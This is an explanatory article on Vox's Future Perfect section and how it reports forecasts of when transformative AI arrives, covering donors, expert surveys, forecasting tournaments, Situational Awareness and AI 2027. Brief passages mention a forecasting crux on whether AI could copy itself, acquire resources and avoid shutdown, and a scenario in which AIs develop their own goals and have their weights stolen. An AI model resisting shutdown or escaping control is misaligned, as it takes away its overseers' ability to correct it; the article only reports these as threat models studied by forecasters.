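# Vox Future Perfect's coverage of when transformative AI will arrive

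## Future Perfect and the question of when transformative AI arrives

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that covers global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other problems that its founders thought the press neglected. Vox launched it in October 2018 and took its outlook from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival, so the section has covered AI from the start. The urgency of the threat depends partly on when such AI arrives, so the section's writers have repeatedly covered forecasts of when AI might match people at most intellectual work, or change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

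### Origins and writers

Dylan Matthews, a Vox correspondent, and Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, led the new section. In Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), Matthews said the reason for the section was that some topics that mattered a great deal to human lives got little room in a newspaper's usual sections. Kelsey Piper, a staff writer, said in *Future Perfect*, a talk she gave to effective altruists a year after the launch, that Matthews had been having this argument with Ezra Klein, a founder of Vox, since they covered Senate procedure at the Washington Post. Klein answered then that if they covered what was really important, "we'd never write about anything but malaria".

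Piper told the audience that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists, but that "Future Perfect is not an EA project". She compared it to sports journalism, which assumes that readers care about sport but has no obligation to any team. Neither side wanted the movement's name on the section, because effective altruists did not want the public to see a news outlet as representing them, and Vox did not want readers to think it chose articles for the good they would do. Even so, in mid-2024 Vox's *Kelsey Piper* page described Future Perfect as an "effective-altruism-inspired section".

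Future Perfect's first writers were Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins. According to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect* page, the team was Matthews, Piper, Sigal Samuel and Kenny Torrella by late 2021, and had grown to nine, including Bryan Walsh, by August 2022. Piper, Matthews and Samuel wrote most of the articles on when powerful AI might come. Piper and Matthews have since left. Piper went to The Argument, a liberal magazine. Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* reported its launch and first hires in August 2025, and The Argument's *The Team* says she covers AI there too. In October 2025 Matthews joined Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, according to *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* (Roush, 2025). Walsh joined the same funder, now renamed Coefficient Giving, in August 2026. *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* (Roush, 2026) described Future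 Perfect without mentioning effective altruism.

### Funding, disclosure and the question of independence

Grants have paid for much of Future Perfect's work. The Rockefeller Foundation funded its launch with $380,000 over 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* says the foundation gave "very little editorial direction". Rockefeller did not renew the grant, which Piper attributed to the project being a stretch from the foundation's usual work. Later donors were closer to effective altruism. The EA Forum page lists James McClave, a trader at Jane Street, for 2020; Animal Charity Evaluators for 2020 and 2021; and the BEMC Foundation, which McClave runs with his wife, Emily Berger, for 2021 to 2023.

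McClave connects Future Perfect to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Tolan (2024), in *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group*, reported for CNN that McClave had invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022, and that the BEMC Foundation had given Future Perfect about $2.5 million in all. That is more than six times the Rockefeller grant. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another early investor in Anthropic, and his family foundation also gave the section $200,000 in August 2022 for a reporting project on obstacles to technological progress. FTX collapsed that November. According to InfluenceWatch, a site hostile to Vox's politics, Vox Media put the project on hold and promised the unspent balance to any restitution fund.

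Future Perfect is linked to OpenAI through its parent company, Vox Media. In May 2024 Vox Media signed an agreement that lets ChatGPT draw on its sites' current articles when answering questions, with citations and links back. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) noted that neither side disclosed the terms. According to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with Vox Media*, the deal also lets Vox Media use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including a shopping tool. By mid-2024, Future Perfect therefore had a major donor with a stake in one leading AI company, and its parent company had a contract with another.

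Vox prints a general ethics statement on its writers' pages, with the same wording on Piper's page and *Dylan Matthews*. According to the statement, foundations and individual donors support the section in part, staff make editorial decisions separately from fundraising, and writers disclose relevant personal donations. It names no donor. In *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026), Vox promises a disclosure whenever it writes about a company with which it has a current grant or investment relationship. Read literally, that promise doesn't fit Vox's ties to OpenAI or Anthropic well, because the OpenAI agreement is a commercial licence and Future Perfect receives funding from one of Anthropic's investors, not from Anthropic itself. Both ties would instead fall under a broader clause, under which Vox discloses conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate".

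If a section's donors, writers and quoted experts all belong to one circle, their agreement that powerful AI may come soon is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have formed the view together. This problem bears more directly on timelines than the risk of a donor pressuring a writer, which disclosure addresses, and it can arise without misconduct. Piper said in 2019 that she found many of her stories by reading academic journals and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In criticizing The Argument, The Nation (2025) complained of a "convergence of interests" between billionaires and rationalist writers. The Argument's backers include Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving. The same reasoning would apply to Future Perfect.

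Vox answers in its guidelines that funding supports the work but "doesn't dictate our reporting". Piper had gone further, telling her audience that Future Perfect would probably refuse money directly from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, because it might leave readers, "and possibly us", feeling that the writers were not free. She said that if GiveWell, the charity evaluator that the section often recommends, turned out to be buying yachts, Future Perfect would report that in detail. She also thought that grants helped by freeing the section from traffic targets. Without them, she said, it would have moved towards the subjects that drew the most readers, including AI, which would mean that the donations limited the amount of AI coverage.

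The work itself offers some evidence of independence. In 2024 Piper published leaked documents showing how OpenAI, a business partner of her employer, had pressed departing employees to keep quiet. This is a limited test, though, since many effective altruists were already critical of OpenAI. Tough reporting on Anthropic or on the movement's own funders would be stronger evidence. Readers also have to judge article by article whether the writers heard from a wide enough range of experts, because no rule about donors can settle that.

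### Timelines before ChatGPT

In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, best given as probabilities spread over years. Future Perfect's early articles dealt mostly with whether the risk was real, rather than when AI would arrive. *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (Piper, 2018), published within three weeks of the launch, explained why the danger was more than one billionaire's odd preoccupation. A longer explainer, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, followed on 21 December 2018. According to a summary by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2018), it described what AI is and then the arguments that it could endanger humanity. CHAI had an interest in the piece, since Piper quoted its founder, Stuart Russell, and Rosie Campbell, then on its staff. The explainer drew on researchers in the effective altruism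 movement but was written for a general audience. Two years later, the EA Handbook (2020), a set of readings for newcomers to the movement, used it to open its unit on AI risk.

This kind of argument doesn't need a precise date. If making AI safe takes decades of research, the work is worth starting now whether the dangerous systems are 20 years away or 60. The next year, *Is this the most important century in human history?* (Piper, 2019) was similarly imprecise about time, covering a dispute among philosophers in which the unit of time was a century.

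A large new survey of machine learning researchers provided a firmer number in late 2018. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) asked each respondent for three points on a curve of probability against time, then averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. For automating all human jobs, the estimate was 120 years.

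Those two answers are hard to reconcile. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every job. The 75-year gap must come largely from the wording, because respondents imagined different things when they read "every task" and "all jobs". On narrower skills they were sometimes too cautious. They expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026, but Piper observed in *Is AI progress slowing down?* in December 2024 that teachers could no longer really set essays as homework, because so many students handed in AI-written ones.

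### What the date is a date of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Forecasts can differ by years depending on how each part of that definition is read. "Most" might mean 51% of occupations or 95%. "As well as people" might mean as well as an average worker or the best in the field, and the definition leaves open whether the AI must also be cheaper. Coefficient Giving, in a discussion of long-range forecasting, used Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. Grace and colleagues used the same term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Someone with a single view of AI's future could still give dates decades apart for the two.

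"Transformative AI" avoids some of this by defining the technology by its effects. The term covers any AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, linked the term to AI that could speed up scientific and technological progress, which he saw as the most likely way to change the world radically in a short time.

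Three milestones that come up in the forecasts show how far apart the targets can be.

An effect like that of the industrial revolution has to occur across economies and societies, so a capable model in a laboratory does not count. Firms have to adopt it, regulators have to allow it, and somebody has to build the power stations and factories it needs. Historians might agree on the date only years afterwards. But this milestone does not require AI to be good at everything, and very strong AI in a handful of sciences might be enough.

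Whether AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations is a question of ability that examiners could, in principle, test. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate predictions, about a milestone of this sort. Because the milestone covers all such occupations, its date depends on the last one in which AI surpasses the top professionals. AI could surpass the best accountants, programmers and radiologists and still miss the milestone because of one occupation, such as one that relies on years of trust between two people. Plumbers and surgeons would not delay it, since their work is largely physical.

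Replacing an AI company's programmers is a much narrower milestone, because it involves one occupation in firms that have strong reasons to automate it and can check much of the output by running it. Forecasters care about it because later advances could arrive faster if AI takes over the building of AI. *AI 2027* bases its scenario on this mechanism. Whether advances would arrive much faster is a crux, a question whose answer would change minds on at least one side. Programming is only part of AI research, and experiments also need computing power, which better code does not supply.

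The definitions of these milestones only partly determine their order. AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation can also do an AI company's programming, but AI that can do the programming won't necessarily outperform professionals in the other occupations. An upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution could come before AI masters every desk job, if partial automation is powerful enough, or long after, if institutions adapt slowly. Two forecasters whose dates are 20 years apart may therefore agree about the technology and differ only in which milestone they are dating or how quickly they expect people to adopt it.

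### The most likely year and the middle year

Even with the milestone fixed, a single year is a poor summary of a forecast. Two summaries are common. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. Imagine a forecaster who, at the end of 2026, assigns these probabilities to the arrival of AGI:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
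|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 10% | 22% |
| 2029 | 8% | 30% |
| 2030 | 7% | 37% |
| 2031 | 6% | 43% |
| 2032 | 5% | 48% |
| 2033 | 4% | 52% |
| 2034 | 3% | 55% |
| 2035 | 3% | 58% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 22% | 80% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, which has a 12% probability, more than any other single year. (The 22% for 2036 to 2050, spread evenly over 15 years, comes to about 1.5% a year.) The median is 2033, the first year in which the running total passes 50%. It is later than the mode because the forecast is lopsided, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but can be late by any number of years. A reporter who wrote that this forecaster "expects AGI in 2027" would be naming the most likely year, but the forecaster sees an 88% chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

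The same table shows why forecasters can seem to keep postponing their predictions. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The 12% for 2027 drops out, and dividing each remaining figure by 0.88 brings the total back to 100%. The mode is now 2028. The new median is the year when the original figures, added up from 2028, pass 44, which is half of the remaining 88 points. They reach 43 in 2034 and 46 in 2035, so the median moves from 2033 to 2035. The median moves two years later after only one year has passed, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

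## Reporting on what experts and superforecasters predict

Dylan Matthews wrote two articles for Future Perfect about attempts to measure what well-informed people believe about AI. The first, *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (March 2024), was about the risk of catastrophe, but participants in the study it covered also disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive, as well as what it would do.

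### The dispute over risk

The study came from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for identifying superforecasters. In earlier work they had found that experts gave far higher odds of an AI disaster than superforecasters did. To find out why, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. Of the 22 participants, those worried about AI were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They read new material and argued with the other side, with a moderator. The experts spent a median of 31 hours on the project, and the superforecasters spent a median of 80.

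Neither group changed its estimate much after the reading and argument. The worried group lowered its estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, from 25% to 20%. The sceptics raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group still thought catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did.

The researchers also looked for cruxes that events might settle within a few years. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a "yes" would worry them more, and the experts said a "no" would reassure them. But when the researchers paired each worried participant with a sceptic, the average gap between their odds of catastrophe was 22.7 percentage points.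 The researchers calculated that learning the answer to the most informative crux would narrow that gap by only 1.2 points, so most of the participants' disagreement was not about the next few years.

The two groups differed much more about the longer term. The sceptics generally expected human-level AI to take longer. Some thought it needed fundamental breakthroughs in method, and many thought it would have to include robots able to do physical work, which they expected to be much harder than writing code or text. Expecting a later arrival lowers the estimated risk by 2100, since AI that arrives in 2090 would have only ten years to cause a catastrophe before then. But timing can't explain the whole gap in their risk estimates. If both groups had thought human-level AI equally dangerous once built, the sceptics would have had to put its chance of arriving this century below 1%.

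The two groups' forecasts were much closer on a question with a longer horizon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group's was 40%. This fits the idea that they disagreed partly about timing. But the question also counted milder outcomes, such as major falls in population or very low well-being, so the longer period may explain only some of the agreement.

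Matthews gave most weight to a difference in outlook. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but one thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, and the other thought it was that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves. He ended by saying he still did not know how worried to be. That was a fair conclusion to draw from a study of 22 people whom the researchers had chosen because they disagreed, which could show why such people differ but not how common either view is among experts.

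### The 2022 tournament

Eighteen months later, Matthews wrote about the pace of progress in Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025). The full headline added that all of them had been wrong. He opened with a conversation between two people who follow the field closely and had recently changed their minds in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark and was known for deflating optimistic predictions, now expected AGI sooner because researchers had made progress on obstacles such as models' weakness at recalling and applying what they had learned. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI scientists on his podcast, had become more pessimistic because he saw no easy way to make models learn continuously, as people do on the job when they make small improvements after failures. Matthews asked how someone who knew less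 than either of them could tell who was right.

One way to judge forecasters is to check how well they have predicted before. The Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts that allow such a check in June 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast accurately. The participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

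Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. Four of those concerned how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the researchers listed the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
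| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

### Who was wrong, and by how much

Both groups gave all four results less than even odds, and AI did better than they expected each time. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have put more probability on the outcomes than either group did. A forecast of 10% isn't wrong just because the event happens, since one in ten such events should happen. The four questions are also closely related, so a single mistake about how fast language models were improving could have caused all four misses. That makes them weaker evidence of poor judgement than misses on four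 unrelated subjects would be.

The headline also left out that the experts gave the AI results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, though, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

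The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts missed by more on both.

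Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one based on nothing changing and the other on the current trend continuing. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

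The superforecasters' background may help to explain their trouble with AI. Most of them earned the title in an earlier tournament on geopolitics, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Forecasters in that field often do well by expecting little to change, but the same habit leads to errors when AI test scores are climbing quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a similar pattern in an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better at predicting benchmark scores, while superforecasters kept underestimating them.

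Some shorter-term forecasts have been at least partly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected the best score to be 40%, and it was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Both of these clear misses were too low, even though forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three and the forecasters already knew how capable chatbots had become.

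None of this helps much in choosing between dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of long-run risk. That test concerned risk, not dates, and the tournament's question on AGI has yet to resolve. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The benchmark results are a reason to think both figures are too low, but how much too low depends on whether high test scores lead quickly to AI that can do most intellectual work. Chollet and Patel were arguing about this kind of question, which Matthews could not settle from any score on MATH.

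### Future Perfect's own predictions

Future Perfect's staff also make forecasts, which Vox publishes each January and scores at the end of the year. Their only AI prediction for 2025 was Matthews's 30% chance that a major lab would formally claim to have achieved AGI. No lab did, and he marked the forecast correct in Vox's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025). He admitted that he had left Chinese companies off his list of possible claimants because he had not foreseen the rise of DeepSeek. He also wrote that he would be surprised if any lab made the claim in 2026.

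Under the scoring rule, a prediction counts as correct if the writer gave it more than 50% and it happened, or less than 50% and it did not. Matthews would have received the same mark for saying 1% or 49%. A sensible forecast can also count as incorrect, as when a colleague gave a 30% chance to a sports gambling scandal that then occurred. The year's total of 19 correct, four incorrect and two undecided therefore shows roughly how often the staff leaned the right way, but not how good their percentages were. The AI prediction was also about what a company would announce, which depends on its marketing and contracts as well as its models.

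The predictions for 2026 had more to do with AI's abilities. In Vox's *26 things we think will happen in 2026* (2026), Sigal Samuel gave a 75% chance that some AI system would complete a task that takes people 16 hours, succeeding on at least half of its attempts. She based this on METR's measure of "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a person if a model can finish it at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached four hours and 49 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, reaching 16 hours would take about 1.7 doublings, or roughly 12 months, so her 75% meant she expected progress to match or beat the trend. She warned readers not to conclude that AI would take their jobs by then, because METR measures success at particular kinds of task.

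The other three AI predictions had little to do with timelines. Samuel gave a 90% chance that the United States would pass no comprehensive law on AI safety. Bryan Walsh gave a 60% chance that a mainly AI-generated song would reach number one on the Billboard Hot 100, and Umair Irfan gave an 80% chance that data centres would use less than 3% of the world's electricity. Vox is due to score all four predictions at the end of December 2026.

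### Distant dates in a fast year

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also repeatedly surveyed a standing panel to track how opinions change. Its members include AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The panel's dates for AGI are much later than those in most of the news about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

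The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so a reporter who gave that figure without the assumption would overstate experts' confidence. If there is an 80% chance of arrival this century and half of that falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median without the assumption in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

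In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared recent forecasts with results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts had been somewhat closer. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

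Todd gives examples of AI progress outpacing forecasts. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Progress on open mathematical problems was even further ahead of forecasts. In December 2024, pollsters asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by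 the end of 2027.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030, so he had some reason to welcome signs of fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to compare. The company leaders' remarks are also less precise than the panel's numbers, so scoring them takes more judgement. But he marked down his own predictions too, and the panel's figures support him. In the survey of April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

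The definition of AGI explains much of why a panel with that record still puts it around 2050. A system must be on sale and must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, so a single lagging occupation can delay the date. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

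On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important to society as agriculture by 2040. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the dates they gave. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but many of the experts seem to expect AI to change the world before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI.

The panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and that agreement may come later than the technology. This kind of question is easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, and at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the mistake.

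Expectations of a slowdown are also part of the explanation. The experts thought that the 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. Superforecasters predicted 2028, much closer to the trend. In 2022 they had expected the slowest progress of any group, but on this question they now expected faster progress than the experts did.

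The economy is one area where the forecasters' caution has served them well. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who had agreed with them, found that they were right. Someone who sees AI solving famous problems while the economy changes little can reasonably conclude that AGI is still far off, or at least that test scores are a bad measure of how close it is.

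That makes the panel's position coherent, but the panel has mostly underestimated AI's abilities, which is a reason to move its dates earlier. We can't tell from its track record how many years earlier, because that record mainly covers benchmarks and revenue over short periods, and the date of AGI depends on whichever abilities turn out to be hardest. The survey also closed on 11 May 2026, four months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, so the panellists chose 2050 and 2047 without knowing about it.

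## Reporting on two forecasts of AGI around 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and a scenario called *AI 2027* (2025) both described AGI arriving around 2027, more than 20 years before the expert panel's median of 2050. Both extended recent trends and then relied on AI taking over AI research and speeding up progress.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024) online that June. For most people he "appeared seemingly overnight", according to Fortune (2025). By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted, and Fortune later described a hedge fund of $1.5 billion. He therefore stands to gain if investors come to share his expectations, though he has also staked money and reputation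 on them.

Bmann Consulting's *Article* reproduces his summary of the argument. Computing power had been adding about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms about the same again. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of roughly 3.2, the square root of ten. An algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result is worth as much as twice the computers, so the two gains multiply:

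| Source of progress | Rise in one year | Rise in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| Both together | 10 times | 10,000 times |

Aschenbrenner added to this what he called "unhobbling", the gains from giving a model tools and time to think instead of making it answer at once. He compared the total with the progress in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when he thought AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. He thought another jump of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

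Small errors in the yearly rates have large effects. If the two trends had together added 0.7 of an order of magnitude a year instead of one, the rise over four years would have been 630-fold, about a sixteenth of the original figure. The inference from computation to ability is even less certain. GPT-4 could outscore many adults in an exam but couldn't do a week's work unsupervised, so a school age is a poor description of its ability.

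Two months later, Trent Kannegieter (2024) made the general form of this objection in *AI Timelines and National Security*, written for the legal site Lawfare. He argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI's imminence rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. One assumption, that training runs would keep growing, has held up poorly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, although they were very unsure because companies hide these figures. Abilities still kept improving, and Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work by taking time to think. The part of Aschenbrenner's argument for which he gave no yearly rate may have mattered more than he could show in 2024.

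He argues that AGI would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by automating the AI companies' own research. A company with one AI that can do a researcher's job can run many copies of it day and night. At the past rate of half an order of magnitude a year, people would need a decade to improve algorithms 100,000-fold. If the copies worked ten times as fast, they would need one year. His calculation for the first four years extends trends that researchers had observed, but nobody had yet observed AI speeding up research tenfold. The copies would also have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments.

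### Piper's account of *AI 2027*

Piper wrote about *AI 2027* seven weeks after its publication, in Vox's *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025). The rest of the headline was a question about how realistic the forecast was. Future Perfect does not appear to have published an article devoted to Aschenbrenner's essay.

She opened by asking readers to imagine that the recent pace of progress would last a few more years. AI had already gone from writing a few reasonable sentences to writing think tank reports of reasonable quality, and from being unable to code to writing mediocre code in small programs. In her scenario, a company would build a model later in 2025 specifically to train other models. That model would help the company pull ahead of its competitors, and in 2026 the company would release AI that handled a wide range of tasks and worked much like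 an employee.

This follows the scenario's mechanism closely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a company called OpenBrain, with rivals three to nine months behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the scenario, the AI agents of 2025 can order a burrito or make large changes to code, but they are expensive and unreliable. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest data centres to train a model using 200 times as much computation as GPT-4's training took.

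Alexander (2025) summarized the rest of the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The American government gives AI companies a role something like that of defence contractors, China steals the leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and an arms race begins. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

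The scenario requires progress to accelerate, not just to continue steadily, which was the condition Piper opened with. This is why the imaginary company's decision to build an AI researcher matters so much in her version too.

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. Alexander said at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and that readers could treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the authors expected events to go more slowly in about four cases out of five. The scenario's page did not carry a note about this until 22 November 2025, so readers who went there from Vox in May could easily have taken 2027 for the date by which the authors thought AGI more likely than not.

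### The trouble with a vivid story

The scenario reached people who rarely read forecasts, including Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought its style was part of the reason. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he called the scenario "undeniably vivid" and compared passages about a troubled president to a thriller.

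Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a plot has five turns, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole plot has a chance of about 17%. Eli Lifland, another author of the scenario, accepts this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the scenario's AIs develop, and said that any specific guess about such goals would be unlikely to be right.

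The plot can be unlikely without AGI by 2027 or 2028 being unlikely, because other sequences of events also lead there. The authors defended the detail by saying it would let people check later who had been right. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, reported in February 2026 that progress in 2025 on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The speed-up of AI research, on which the later plot depends, was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025.

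They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the pace expected from the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model that the graph should have illustrated. A grader could therefore call the forecast too aggressive or almost exactly right, depending on which curve they used.

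### How the authors' dates moved

By early 2026 the authors' dates had moved later. Since then they have moved earlier three times. Two of these updates concerned the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The medians below come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

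| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change was based partly on data and partly on judgement. METR's time horizon had been growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

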